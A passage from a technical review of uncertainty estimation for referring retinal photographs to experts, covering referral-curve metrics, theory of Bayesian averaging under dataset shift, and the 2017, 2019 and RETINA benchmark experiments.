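Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average performance over all referral rates. This makes methods easy to rank, but the average includes rates that no clinic would use, such as 95%. A method can also rank first because it is more accurate before any referral. Bernhardt and colleagues give the example of an ensemble, whose curve may be higher than a single network's even if their uncertainty estimates identify errors equally well.

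The area also depends heavily on the few most confident errors. Suppose a model misclassifies one of 100 images. If that error is its most confident prediction, the image is retained throughout, and the error rate rises from 1% with all images retained to 100% with only one left. The average error rate over the curve is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100)/100, or 5.2%. If the error is instead the 50th most confident prediction, the average is 0.7%.

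This weighting is defensible in medicine, because referral never catches the most confident errors. However, Traub and colleagues show that it can produce misleading rankings. On CIFAR-10, a handful of confident errors out of 446 put one method ahead of another that was more accurate and better at ranking its errors. The images behind those few errors turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled. The same could happen on EyePACS, because its original grades also contain mistakes.

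Traub and colleagues propose dividing the retained errors by all the images instead of by the retained ones. The most confident error then weighs about twice as much as one in the middle, not seven times. If A is the error-detection AUROC, the area under their curve is

(1 − A) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

and lower is better. At 85% accuracy, it is 0.011 for perfect ranking, 0.075 for random referral and 0.139 for reversed ranking. Switching to this score changed the top three of 13 methods on five of their six datasets.

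### How accuracy can rise while AUC collapses

The referral curve for accuracy can rise while the one for AUC falls. Suppose a test set has 50 diseased and 50 healthy eyes, and the network has an accuracy of 85% and an AUC of 0.92. The clinic refers the more uncertain half. The 50 retained images are 45 diseased eyes and 5 healthy ones, all with scores near 1 that don't rank the diseased eyes above the healthy ones. Accuracy on the retained images rises to 90%, because the network classifies all 50 as diseased, but AUC falls to about 0.5.

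The network calls all 50 diseased, so it is right on 45 and its accuracy has risen to 90%. Five of the original 15 errors remain, where random referral would have left seven or eight. The AUC, meanwhile, has fallen to about 0.5. Counting the pairs of diseased and healthy images shows why:

| Diseased image | Healthy image | Pairs | Diseased image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Retained | 225 | about 113 |
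| Retained | Referred | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Referred | Retained | 25 | 0 |
| Referred | Referred | 225 | 162 |
| All | All | 2,500 | about 2,300 (92%) |

Most of the original AUC came from the 2,025 easy pairs in the second row, and referral removed the healthy eye from every one of them. Only the 225 pairs in the first row remain, and their scores are too close together to rank. Referral has narrowed the spread of the scores and raised the share of diseased eyes from 50% to 90%. With that class mix, the accuracy overstates how well the model performs, since a program that called every retained eye diseased would also get 90%.

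AUC on the retained cases can fall even without dataset shift. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) studied a credit-scoring dataset in which 6.7% of cases were positive. When they set aside the least confident cases, as is usual, AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.738 as the target share of cases retained went from 99% to 75%. When they chose which cases to set aside so as to protect AUC, it rose from 0.868 to 0.904, with some loss of accuracy. A falling AUC curve is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates have failed, unless the accuracy curve and the errors in each class also indicate failure.

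### A fixed rate and a fixed threshold

Each point on a referral curve fixes the share of images referred. To find the most uncertain 20% of the shifted images, a researcher needs the whole shifted dataset, and measuring accuracy on the rest also requires labels. A clinic sees one patient at a time, so it has to refer patients using an uncertainty threshold chosen earlier on other images.

Raising or lowering the uncertainties doesn't change the referral curve if the images stay in the same order, so the curve can't show whether a fixed threshold still refers the intended share of images. Suppose the clinic refers images with uncertainty above 0.50 nats because 20% of the validation images exceeded that value. If a new camera makes the network's outputs more extreme, only 5% of the new images might exceed the threshold. The referral curve for these images still has a point at 20%, and it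 may look excellent, but the clinic is operating at 5%. If the new photographs are blurry instead, 60% might exceed the threshold, more than the experts can review.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how a change in the mix of requests affects a selection rule, using CLINC, a collection of user requests that includes some outside the system's scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, a rule fixed beforehand was right on only 75.3% of the requests it accepted. Correcting the rule for the exact new mix brought this back to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. A screening programme with a new population would rarely know its new mix of cases so exactly.

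A clinic can restore the fixed referral rate by collecting a week's photographs and sending an expert the fifth that the network is least certain about, similar to the waiting list that Filos and colleagues suggest. This keeps the workload steady, but the expert sees no extra images in a week when the network makes twice as many mistakes.

### Missed disease and the lower cut-off

A missed case and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount. If the labels in the example above were swapped, the retained images would be 45 healthy eyes and 5 diseased ones, all with scores near 0. Accuracy would again be 90% and AUC about 0.5, but five people with referable disease would get an all-clear. The two situations differ in the number of false negatives and the sensitivity among the retained images.

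One of Mardhani's tests has this problem. He trained an SNGP last layer on APTOS, applied it to DDR and referred the most uncertain 20% of images, ranked by entropy. His counts imply that accuracy on the retained images rose from 59.9% to 61.5%, while sensitivity fell from 27.0% to 21.6%. Missed cases dropped from 616 to 519, but referring a random 20% of images would have left about 493, so the ranking was worse than chance at picking out missed disease.

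Even a real fall in missed cases may have little to do with Bayesian methods, because lowering the cut-off reduces them in any network. Mardhani calls a comparison with a lower cut-off a necessary control. On DDR, a network with an ordinary last layer and a cut-off of 0.03 missed no cases but falsely flagged 928 of 1,034 healthy eyes.

With two classes, referring every image above a given entropy means referring every image whose predicted probability of disease lies between some value t and 1 − t. The software then clears only the images below t, as it would with no referral and a cut-off of t, so it misses the same diseased eyes either way. With referral, an expert reads the images between t and 1 − t, whereas with the lower cut-off they all count as positive.

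In Mardhani's best result on APTOS, his SNGP layer missed three cases among 366 images without referral and none after he referred 73 of the images. The retained images included 14 false alarms, and by his counts 48 of the referred eyes were healthy, so 62 healthy eyes needed some human attention. Lowering the same model's cut-off to 0.20 instead also eliminated the missed cases but produced 67 false alarms. Referral's main advantage was that most of the 62 healthy eyes needed only a second look at the photograph.

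A cut-off other than 0.5 also complicates the measurement of uncertainty. Entropy is highest at a predicted probability of 0.5, but if the cut-off is 0.2, the borderline images are those near 0.2. Bernhardt and colleagues chose a cut-off that gave 20% false alarms on the validation images, so they left entropy out of their EyePACS comparison.

A fair test of a Bayesian method lets the ordinary network lower its cut-off too, gives both the same number of expert readings, and compares their missed cases and false alarms. If only the Bayesian method can refer images to experts, and the ordinary network is held to a cut-off of 0.5, the comparison may attribute gains to the Bayesian method that the ordinary network might also have made.

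## What theory predicts when the data shift

The case for Bayesian averaging under dataset shift assumes that weight settings which agree on the training photographs will disagree on unfamiliar ones. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that Bayes' rule does not guarantee this disagreement. Its counterexample has only two candidate functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. The data come from g and cover a limited range of inputs. Once there is enough data to rule out h, the posterior puts all its probability on g, and epistemic uncertainty is zero even outside that range. A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so some disagreement is likely, but how much and where depend on the network and the prior.

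### Very far from the data

The most firmly proved result in favour of Bayesian methods concerns extreme inputs. Most image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that such networks are almost always very confident far from their training data. When an input is scaled up far enough, the network's score grows in proportion and the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

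Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps this limit below 100%, even if it covers only the last layer. The proof uses a standard approximation to the average prediction.

The limit can still be very high. Suppose the score is w·x, and w has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. For a huge positive x, each draw of w gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the average approaches the share of draws that are positive, 84%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it approaches 99.997%, and the image would not be referred at any sensible threshold. The theorem also has little bearing on a photograph from a different camera, because pixel values have a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes this point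 about inputs in general.

### How averaging can add noise

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied more ordinary changes. Covariate shift is dataset shift in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, as with a new camera. They sampled weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which approximates the true posterior much more closely than variational inference but requires too much computation for large networks.

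On CIFAR-10, a collection of small object photographs, an HMC average was over five percentage points more accurate than a deterministic network on ordinary test images. But on heavily pixelated versions, it classified 44% correctly, against 69% for the deterministic network.

The explanation starts with pixels that never vary. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The first-layer weights attached to them are multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the fit to the training data and their posterior is the same as their prior. In a deterministic network, weight decay pushes these weights to zero, whereas a Bayesian neural network draws them at random from the prior. If noise brightens the corners at test time, those random weights affect the prediction.

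A small example shows the effect. Let x₁ be 1 for a diseased eye and 0 for a healthy one, and let x₂ be a feature of the camera that was always 0 in training. The network computes

h = x₁ + w·x₂,  score = 4h − 2

and converts the score to a probability. For simplicity, the training data have fixed everything except w, which keeps its prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new camera then produces photographs with x₂ = 5.

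| Network | Camera | Diseased eye | Healthy eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (w = 0) | Old or new | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Bayesian, linear | Old | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Bayesian, linear | New | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Bayesian, with h replaced by max(0, h) | New | 0.59 | 0.52 |

In the linear network, averaging moves both probabilities close to 0.5, as its advocates hope, and keeps each on the correct side of it. But every photograph from the new camera gets the same extra variance, so their order in the referral queue does not change. Izmailov and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression, where a shift of this kind increases the variance but does not change the mean prediction.

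With a ReLU unit, the healthy eye's predicted probability rises above the cut-off. About half the draws of w make h negative, which the unit sets to zero, giving the old answer of 0.12. The other half raise h, mostly giving a probability near 1, so the errors no longer cancel. The wrong prediction is the more uncertain of the two, so an expert would review that eye first, but the deterministic network classified both eyes correctly without an expert.

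The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training, even if each pixel varies. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, the condition applies to small patches instead of whole images. Adding noise makes these sums vary. Moving the image sideways leaves the patches almost unchanged, and the Bayesian networks performed well on images moved this way.

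*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) extends the point beyond the first layer. Under a Gaussian approximation, the posterior has the prior's variance along every direction in which the fit to the data is flat. Some of these directions are harmless because they only rebalance the weights on either side of a ReLU unit, which doesn't change the network's output for any input.

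### The proposed remedy, and why cruder methods escape

Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer, which they call EmpCov:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a tiny constant. The prior lets weights vary along directions in which the training inputs varied, and hardly at all along the others. On noisy digits, this prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did little for brightened or foggy digits, which needed a different prior, one that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small. On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average still performed worse than the deterministic network.

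EmpCov has a drawback for referral. With ε = 0.0001 in the example above, both probabilities stay within about 0.01 of their old values on the new camera. EmpCov makes the predictions right again, but it also removes the extra uncertainty that could have alerted the clinic to the change of camera.

Most methods in the retinopathy comparisons suffer less from this problem because they are further from the exact posterior. Deep ensembles consist of deterministic networks, and dropout starts from a deterministic network. Mean-field inference treats weights as independent, so it cannot represent a free direction that combines several of them. On noisy digits, a fully connected network scored 70.6% when deterministic, 62.5% with mean-field inference and 43.2% with HMC. On brightened digits, mean-field inference scored highest at 68.9%, compared with 50.6% for the deterministic network and 22.3%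 for HMC. Good results from these methods under shift are therefore weak evidence for Bayesian averaging itself.

### The boundary is not the edge of the data

A two-class network learns a boundary between its classes, and its confidence depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, distinguish this distance from the image's distance from the training data. If an image is far from both, the network will be confident in its prediction even though it was trained on nothing similar.

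For example, a network might learn to recognise referable disease by small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. It could then confidently classify an eye as healthy if the eye had a rare tumour but neither of these signs. Bayesian averaging helps only if the sampled networks use different features, but networks trained on the same photographs may well all rely on haemorrhages.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to the score fixes this. They tested common confidence scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from the training classes, the networks accepted on average over 60% of images from other classes.

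They also point out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, because fewer weight settings remain plausible, even though the model can still encounter unfamiliar images. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer and three classes, more training images made unfamiliar ones harder to detect, until the method did about as badly as a deterministic network.

### Distance-aware models

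Liu and colleagues' reply is to build distance into the model. They ask which prediction has the smallest worst-case error if nothing is known about labels outside the training domain. For two classes the answer is

p = p_model · P(in) + 0.5 · (1 − P(in))

where P(in) is the probability that the image belongs to the training domain. If the network gives a 95% chance of disease and P(in) is 0.4, the prediction becomes 0.68. SNGP, one of the last-layer methods Mardhani tested, is their practical approximation. It works only if the network's features preserve meaningful distances between images.

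It is hard to ensure that a network's features separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Distances between its features separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Training a network to grade retinopathy likewise does not require features that distinguish other eye diseases.

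Distance from the training data can also be the wrong measure of uncertainty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) compares two training sets for a simple classifier. Training on examples clustered near the decision boundary still gives good predictions on distant examples, while training only on examples at the extremes gives poor predictions near the boundary. A retinal network trained only on plainly healthy eyes and eyes with plainly advanced disease would likewise predict poorly on the cases in between.

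Slavutsky and Blei instead make the prior depend on the new input, so that an unusual photograph widens the range of plausible weights. They train on small resamples of the training set that imitate shifts, and report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods. But resampling cannot add a lesion that the training set lacks, so the approach looks more promising for changes in the patient mix than for new diseases.

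A change of camera should not change an eye's grade, so a good screening network should respond to it as little as possible. This makes the change harder to detect, because the less the network responds to it, the less it shows in the network's uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this conflict with a repeating curve. A model with repetition built in predicted held-out points with about half the squared error of a more flexible one, but it was also confident far outside the data. Li and colleagues found the opposite trade-off when they trained a network to be uncertain on a set of outside images. It usually became better at detecting new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10%.

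### Crude posteriors, temperature and priors

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, for linear regression, the predictive variance of mean-field inference is at least as large as the exact posterior's when averaged over the training inputs. In other directions it can be far too small, which fits the usual textbook description of mean-field inference as overconfident.

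Take two features that are always equal in training. Suppose the exact posterior variance is 0.01 along the direction in which they move together and 1, the prior value, along the direction in which they move apart. The best mean-field variance for each weight is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 / (1/0.01 + 1/1) ≈ 0.02

For inputs of equal length, the exact posterior's variance is 100 times larger in the unfamiliar direction than in the familiar one. Mean-field inference gives a variance of 0.02 for both, which is about twice the exact value for familiar inputs and one-fiftieth of it for unfamiliar ones. The approximation that protects against random weights can therefore remove the difference in uncertainty that referral depends on. There is less evidence for neural networks, though in one small test a wider network was less confident than a narrow one on the same data.

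Tempering changes the spread of the posterior by raising it to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) · p(w)]^(1/T)

A temperature T below 1 makes the posterior narrower, or "colder", and this often improves predictions. Researchers disagree about why, and have attributed the improvement to data augmentation, the likelihood and the prior. Odgers and colleagues add the mean-field error. In the example, T multiplies the variance, and no single value corrects it in both directions, because the familiar direction needs a T of about 0.5 and the unfamiliar direction needs about 50. Odgers and colleagues' regression tests on real data followed the same pattern, with cold posteriors closest to the exact answer on familiar data and warmer ones closest on shifted data.

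Izmailov and colleagues tried T = 0.01 with HMC, which helped on some kinds of noise, hurt on brightened digits and made little difference on average. Tempering may also matter less with plenty of data. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that it does not affect predictive performance under conditions that include a large sample. Band and colleagues made a related adjustment when they reweighted the KL term, so their mean-field results partly reflect that choice.

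Priors on network weights are chosen mostly for convenience. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the appeal of the standard ones to how easy they are to sample and calculate with. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network under two Gaussian priors of different widths. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. Good performance on in-domain retinal images therefore cannot show that a prior will give sensible uncertainty on shifted ones.

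### Predictions for retinal photographs

These theorems concern accuracy or the overall level of uncertainty, mostly in simple models. None of them shows that wrong predictions will be more uncertain than right ones, as referral requires. Their extension to retinal networks is a conjecture that can be tested.

| Prediction for retinal networks | What is proved | What is conjectured |
|---|---|---|
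| Image noise hurts networks with random first-layer weights more than deterministic ones; small sideways movements do not | Weights keep their prior along directions in which training patches never vary | Retinal patches have enough such directions, and approximate methods preserve the effect |
| A new camera raises uncertainty without improving the referral order | The order stays the same in a linear classifier if every image shifts equally | Real cameras change photographs in a similarly uniform way |
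| Some eyes with lesions absent from training get a confident all-clear | Bayesian inference does not guarantee uncertainty away from the data | Networks trained on milder disease all overlook the same signs |
| More photographs from the same clinics reduce epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar eyes too | This happens when the posterior narrows to one function | Retinal datasets are large enough for it to matter |
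| The best temperature is higher for shifted photographs than for in-domain ones | Mean-field variance errs in opposite directions in linear regression | The same errors dominate in deep classifiers |

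## First referral experiments, 2017 and 2019

Testing uncertainty by simulated referral on retinal photographs began with Leibig and colleagues, who published in December 2017, before most of the theory in the previous section existed. In 2019, Filos and colleagues presented a wider comparison, with a harder external dataset, at a workshop on Bayesian deep learning. Both studies found that referral by Bayesian uncertainty still helped on photographs from another country. Later work used the same design but overturned several of their conclusions.

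### Dropout networks on EyePACS and Messidor

Leibig and colleagues started from a network that had placed fifth in the Kaggle competition built on EyePACS. They removed the layers that combined a patient's two eyes, added dropout after every convolutional layer and continued training on 80% of the EyePACS training images. They chose a dropout rate of 0.2 as a compromise because training had trouble converging at higher rates. They trained one network to detect referable disease and another to detect any retinopathy, including mild cases.

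At test time, each photograph went through the network 100 times, which took less than 200 milliseconds. The mean of the 100 probabilities was the prediction, and their standard deviation was the uncertainty. One healthy eye had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the network classified it correctly at a cut-off of 0.5. On another eye, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, the network wrongly predicted disease.

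The standard deviation could give a different referral order from two-class entropy, which depends only on the mean. In practice, the entropy of the mean worked about as well, so the standard deviation seems to have added little information beyond the mean.

The table gives the AUC on the retained images at each referral rate.

| Test images | Network | Disease to detect | No referral | 10% | 20% | 30% |
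|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | New | Any | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| EyePACS | New | Referable | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| EyePACS | Original | Referable | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | New | Any | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | New | Referable | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

For referable disease, referring 30% of the images raised the new network's AUC from 0.927 to 0.956 on EyePACS and from 0.955 to 0.978 on Messidor. Farquhar and colleagues replicated the EyePACS result using dropout in a different network, whose AUC rose from 0.930 to 0.951 at the same referral rate.

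The original competition network, which uses images of both of a patient's eyes, had an AUC of 0.947 with no referrals. The new network reached that AUC only after 20% of the images were referred to experts. By this measure, better predictions helped as much as expert review of a fifth of the images.

The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, about ±0.003 on EyePACS and ±0.012 on Messidor for referable disease. But they come from resampling the test results of a single trained network, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

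Messidor was also a mild test of dataset shift, because the network did better there than on EyePACS before any referral. Messidor's own grading scale may partly explain this, because if its grade 2 means severe disease, the test contains fewer eyes just above the cut-off. The 2017 results therefore show that referral can help on a new source where the network already works well, but not whether it helps where the network works badly.

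### Ordinary outputs and Gaussian processes

Leibig and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian step was necessary by switching dropout off at test time and ranking images by the entropy of the ordinary output. Referral based on this ranking helped less than referral based on Monte Carlo dropout. When the task was to detect any retinopathy, using it to refer up to about 30% of the EyePACS images gave a lower AUC than referring images at random. They concluded that their results required Bayesian methods.

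The ordinary output did work as a measure of uncertainty for the original competition network, an exception reported in the paper's methods section. The comparison also used AUC, which can fall on the retained images even when referral removes errors. This property of AUC cannot fully explain the result, because the dropout curves rose on the same measure.

Later evidence suggests that the earlier results depended on the particular networks used. Bernhardt and colleagues found no confidence score that consistently beat the network's ordinary output across six medical datasets, including EyePACS. In Band and colleagues' benchmark, a deterministic network's accuracy on EyePACS rose from 88.6% to 95.9% when the half of the images it was least certain about were referred. A deterministic network can evidently rank its predictions well by how likely they are to be wrong when the data resemble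 its training data.

Leibig and colleagues' other alternative was a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) fitted to 512 features from the dropout network's last hidden layer. It matched the network's performance before referral but improved less as the referral rate rose.

This was a weak version of the method, so the result is only limited evidence about Gaussian processes in general. The researchers wanted to use expectation propagation, but it failed to converge, so they used a Laplace approximation, which others had found to underestimate both the mean and the spread. The features also came from a single pass with dropout off, which discarded any uncertainty in the earlier layers.

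### Which images had high uncertainty

The most uncertain images were mostly those next to the severity cut-off, such as grades 1 and 2 when the task was to detect referable disease. At a lower uncertainty threshold, which still referred less than a quarter of the images, the mix of grades was already close to that of the whole test set, so borderline severity explained only part of the uncertainty. Poor image quality is an obvious candidate for the rest, but Leibig and colleagues did not establish how far the uncertain images overlapped with those that clinicians would call ungradable.

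Leibig and colleagues also tried to compare the network's uncertainty with a physician's. For 5–10% of the images labelled diseased, the patient's other eye was labelled healthy. They argued that such a patient's disease status is undefined and that a doctor would want further examination. With a threshold of 0.2 on the standard deviation, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with conflicting labels, compared with about 8% of the retained ones.

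The network processed only one eye at a time, so it could not have detected the conflict between the two. A simpler explanation is that when one eye is near the cut-off, the patient's other eye is more likely to be on the other side of it. Referring borderline eyes would then produce the same pattern. The finding is reassuring about which patients get a second look, but it is not independent evidence that the network's uncertainty resembles a doctor's.

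To illustrate what the uncertainty measures, Leibig and colleagues trained a small dropout network to separate two classes of points on a plane. With dropout off, the output was close to 0 or 1 everywhere except in a narrow band along the boundary. With dropout on, uncertainty was high across a wider region, wherever a different boundary could plausibly have passed. Some regions far from the training points still had low uncertainty because they lay well to one side of every plausible boundary.

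They then gave the retinal networks 49,101 ImageNet photographs, none of which showed a retina. Average uncertainty was highest on these, lower on EyePACS and lowest on Messidor. The differences were clearer in the networks trained to detect referable disease. But the networks were also uncertain about many EyePACS images, so a threshold on uncertainty would not have reliably screened out photographs of everyday objects.

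The Messidor result is more relevant to dataset shift. The Messidor photographs came from another country, but the network assigned them lower uncertainty on average than photographs from the training source. This was appropriate for referral because the network classified them more accurately. However, a clinic could not have used average uncertainty to detect that the images came from a new source.

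An autoencoder recognised unfamiliar images better than the dropout network did. Autoencoders compress their input and then try to reconstruct it, usually poorly if the input is unfamiliar. Leibig and colleagues trained one to compress the 512 features of each EyePACS image to 32 numbers. Its reconstruction errors were clearly larger on ImageNet than on EyePACS. They were also slightly larger on Messidor, although the dropout network was more certain about Messidor than about EyePACS.

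### The 2019 comparison on APTOS

Filos and colleagues turned the referral experiment into a public benchmark with code others could run. They trained variants of VGG, a standard image network, with about 2.5 million parameters each. Unlike the 2017 networks, these started from random weights. To measure variation between training runs, they trained nine models for each method. They ranked images by predictive entropy and tested the models on EyePACS and APTOS.

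The right-hand columns below are calculated from the reported accuracies. Dropout, for example, misclassified 21.4 of every 100 APTOS images. After the 50 most uncertain images were referred, about 8 errors remained among the other 50, so the referred half contained 63% of the errors. Random referral would catch 50%.

| Method | EyePACS AUC, none → half referred | APTOS AUC, none → half referred | Errors in referred half, EyePACS | Errors in referred half, APTOS |
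|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.820 → 0.849 | 0.738 → 0.763 | 56% | 52% |
| Mean-field | 0.821 → 0.866 | 0.745 → 0.778 | 62% | 59% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.821 → 0.878 | 0.740 → 0.799 | 72% | 63% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.818 → 0.872 | 0.762 → 0.808 | 67% | 63% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.825 → 0.881 | 0.772 → 0.823 | 74% | 69% |

APTOS was a harder test than Messidor. Every method's AUC before referral fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but referral still improved all of them. It raised dropout's AUC by 0.059 on APTOS and 0.057 on EyePACS, so by this measure dropout's uncertainty was as useful on the new photographs as on the old ones. However, the share of errors that referral caught fell for every method.

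Referral did not make up for the shift, either. With half the APTOS images sent to an expert, dropout's AUC on the rest was 0.799, still below the 0.821 it had on EyePACS without referral. At the same referral rate, the ensemble of dropout networks came within 0.002 of its own EyePACS AUC without referral.

Dropout and the deterministic baseline used the same trained weights. On APTOS, they started within 0.002 of each other and ended 0.036 apart, which is the study's cleanest evidence that averaging over samples improved referral.

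This result may not extend to other networks. When the deterministic baseline referred half the cases, that half contained only 52% of its errors on APTOS and 56% on EyePACS, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, even on familiar data. In Band and colleagues' later benchmark, the equivalent figure for a deterministic network on EyePACS works out at 82%. Dropout may have looked valuable in 2019 partly because the confidence of these small networks was so uninformative without it.

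The ensemble of dropout networks had an AUC on APTOS 0.032 higher than a single dropout network before referral and 0.024 higher afterwards. Most of its lead therefore came from better predictions, although it also caught a larger share of its errors. Each ensemble combined several networks, each as large as a single network was allowed to be, so it used more parameters and computation than the methods it beat.

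### The dispute over small regression tasks

Filos and colleagues wanted to replace the field's usual test, a group of small tabular datasets from a repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). A model tested on these datasets might predict house prices in Boston or the strength of concrete from 4 to 16 input numbers, and it typically has one layer of 50 hidden units. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 input numbers.

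Their practical argument is that the UCI benchmarks favor methods that need too much computation for large networks, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Because papers were hard to publish without UCI results, they argued, researchers had worked on computationally intensive refinements of mean-field inference and neglected dropout and ensembles, which scale better.

Filos and colleagues also argue on empirical grounds that the UCI benchmarks rank the methods wrongly. They cite *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Li and colleagues, 2016), which ranked 16 models on ten datasets by log-likelihood (NLL with the sign reversed). Mean-field inference had an average rank of 7.5, the best of any neural network, while dropout had 12.1. On retinal photographs, however, dropout did better than mean-field inference once referral began.

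The contrast is less sharp in the ranking itself. Filos and colleagues described dropout as second to last, but it was 13th of the 16 models. Mean-field inference produced both the best neural network, ranked 7.5, and the worst model overall, ranked 15.1. The better version had two hidden layers and a newer way of estimating gradients, while the worse one was an older version with one layer. Implementation mattered more than the choice between mean-field inference and dropout.

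Training time had distorted other UCI comparisons. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) found in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* that several papers had compared fully trained new methods with dropout networks trained for only 40 epochs. When the three researchers trained dropout for 4,000 epochs and tuned its settings, its log-likelihood on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings improved from −1.99 to −1.21 (higher is better). Across the datasets, it matched or beat most of the methods reported to surpass it. Gal had introduced Monte Carlo dropout with Ghahramani and was an author of both this paper and the 2019 benchmark.

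Filos and colleagues cite this work as evidence that UCI is insufficient for judging methods. The work concludes, more narrowly, that researchers should compare methods under identical conditions. The 2019 paper's summary of UCI results does not meet that standard, because its dropout figures match the 40-epoch figures and its other figures come from separate work.

That summary also undercuts the claim it is meant to support. Mean-field inference has the lowest log-likelihood of the three methods on seven of the nine datasets, which agrees with the retinopathy ranking. But in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019), mean-field inference with one hidden layer beat dropout on eight of the same nine datasets and tied on the ninth. On a ship propulsion dataset, its log-likelihood was 5.91, compared with −1.57 in the summary. The UCI results therefore gave no settled ranking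 for the retinal results to contradict.

The ranking of methods on retinal images also depended on tuning. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on EyePACS, standard mean-field inference had an AUC of 0.636 and did not improve with referral. They then trained the means first as an ordinary network, started the spreads close to zero and stopped training early. With these changes, mean-field inference had an AUC of 0.939 without referral and 0.964 with 30% referral, both higher than dropout's. They warn that the adjusted network is close to deterministic and no longer a proper approximation to the posterior.

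Results from one disease are enough to show that a good UCI score does not guarantee good referral on photographs. They cannot identify the cause, because the two tests differ in the size of the inputs and networks, in whether the model predicts a number or a class, and in whether it is scored on log-likelihood or on performance after referral. They also cannot show that a ranking of methods on retinal images would hold for brain scans or self-driving cars.

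The case against relying on UCI alone is still reasonable, since the point about scale does not depend on any ranking. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis by one of the benchmark's co-authors, keeps that criticism but adds that abandoning UCI completely "may also be a mistake". Tests on photographs can miss failures that regression would expose, because a predicted number can be wrong by any amount, while a classifier's answer is only right or wrong.

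### What simulated referral leaves out

No expert read an image for either study, so the scores cover only the images the software retained. The performance of the whole system also depends on the experts. On APTOS, dropout classified 84.1% of its retained half correctly. Overall accuracy would be 92% if experts read the other half perfectly, and 87% if they were right 90% of the time.

Perfect reading is an especially generous assumption here, because many of the referred images were near the border between mild and moderate disease.

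The referral rates are also per image, not per patient. If 30% of images are uncertain and each patient has one image per eye, the share of patients with at least one uncertain image could be from 30% to 60%. It would be 51% if the two eyes were independent, and is probably lower in practice because a patient's eyes tend to be similar. Reading one eye's image takes less time than examining a patient, but the patient still has to wait for the result.

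Each study tested shift on only one external dataset, which differed from the training data in both cameras and population. The task was easier on Messidor and harder on APTOS, and the two studies give no way to predict which kind of change a clinic will face.

The main limitation of the 2019 conclusions is that they come from small networks that performed much worse than the 2017 network. On EyePACS, the dropout networks had an AUC of 0.821 without referral, compared with 0.927 for the 2017 network, and reached only 0.878 after referring half the images. When Band and colleagues repeated the APTOS test with networks about ten times larger, referral no longer helped dropout. Referring half the images lowered dropout's AUC from 0.940 to 0.874, but raised the AUC of mean-field inference, which had gained least of the Bayesian methods in 2019, from 0.914 to 0.938.

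## The RETINA benchmark

RETINA is the largest comparison of Bayesian methods on retinal photographs. Band and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2019 study, built it in 2021 to extend that study with a network about ten times larger, more methods and a new test of unfamiliar disease severity. Referral worked well for most methods when the shifted images showed more severe disease, and best for Monte Carlo dropout. When the images came from another country, dropout's uncertainty hardly helped identify its errors, but mean-field inference's uncertainty was still useful for this.

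### Design

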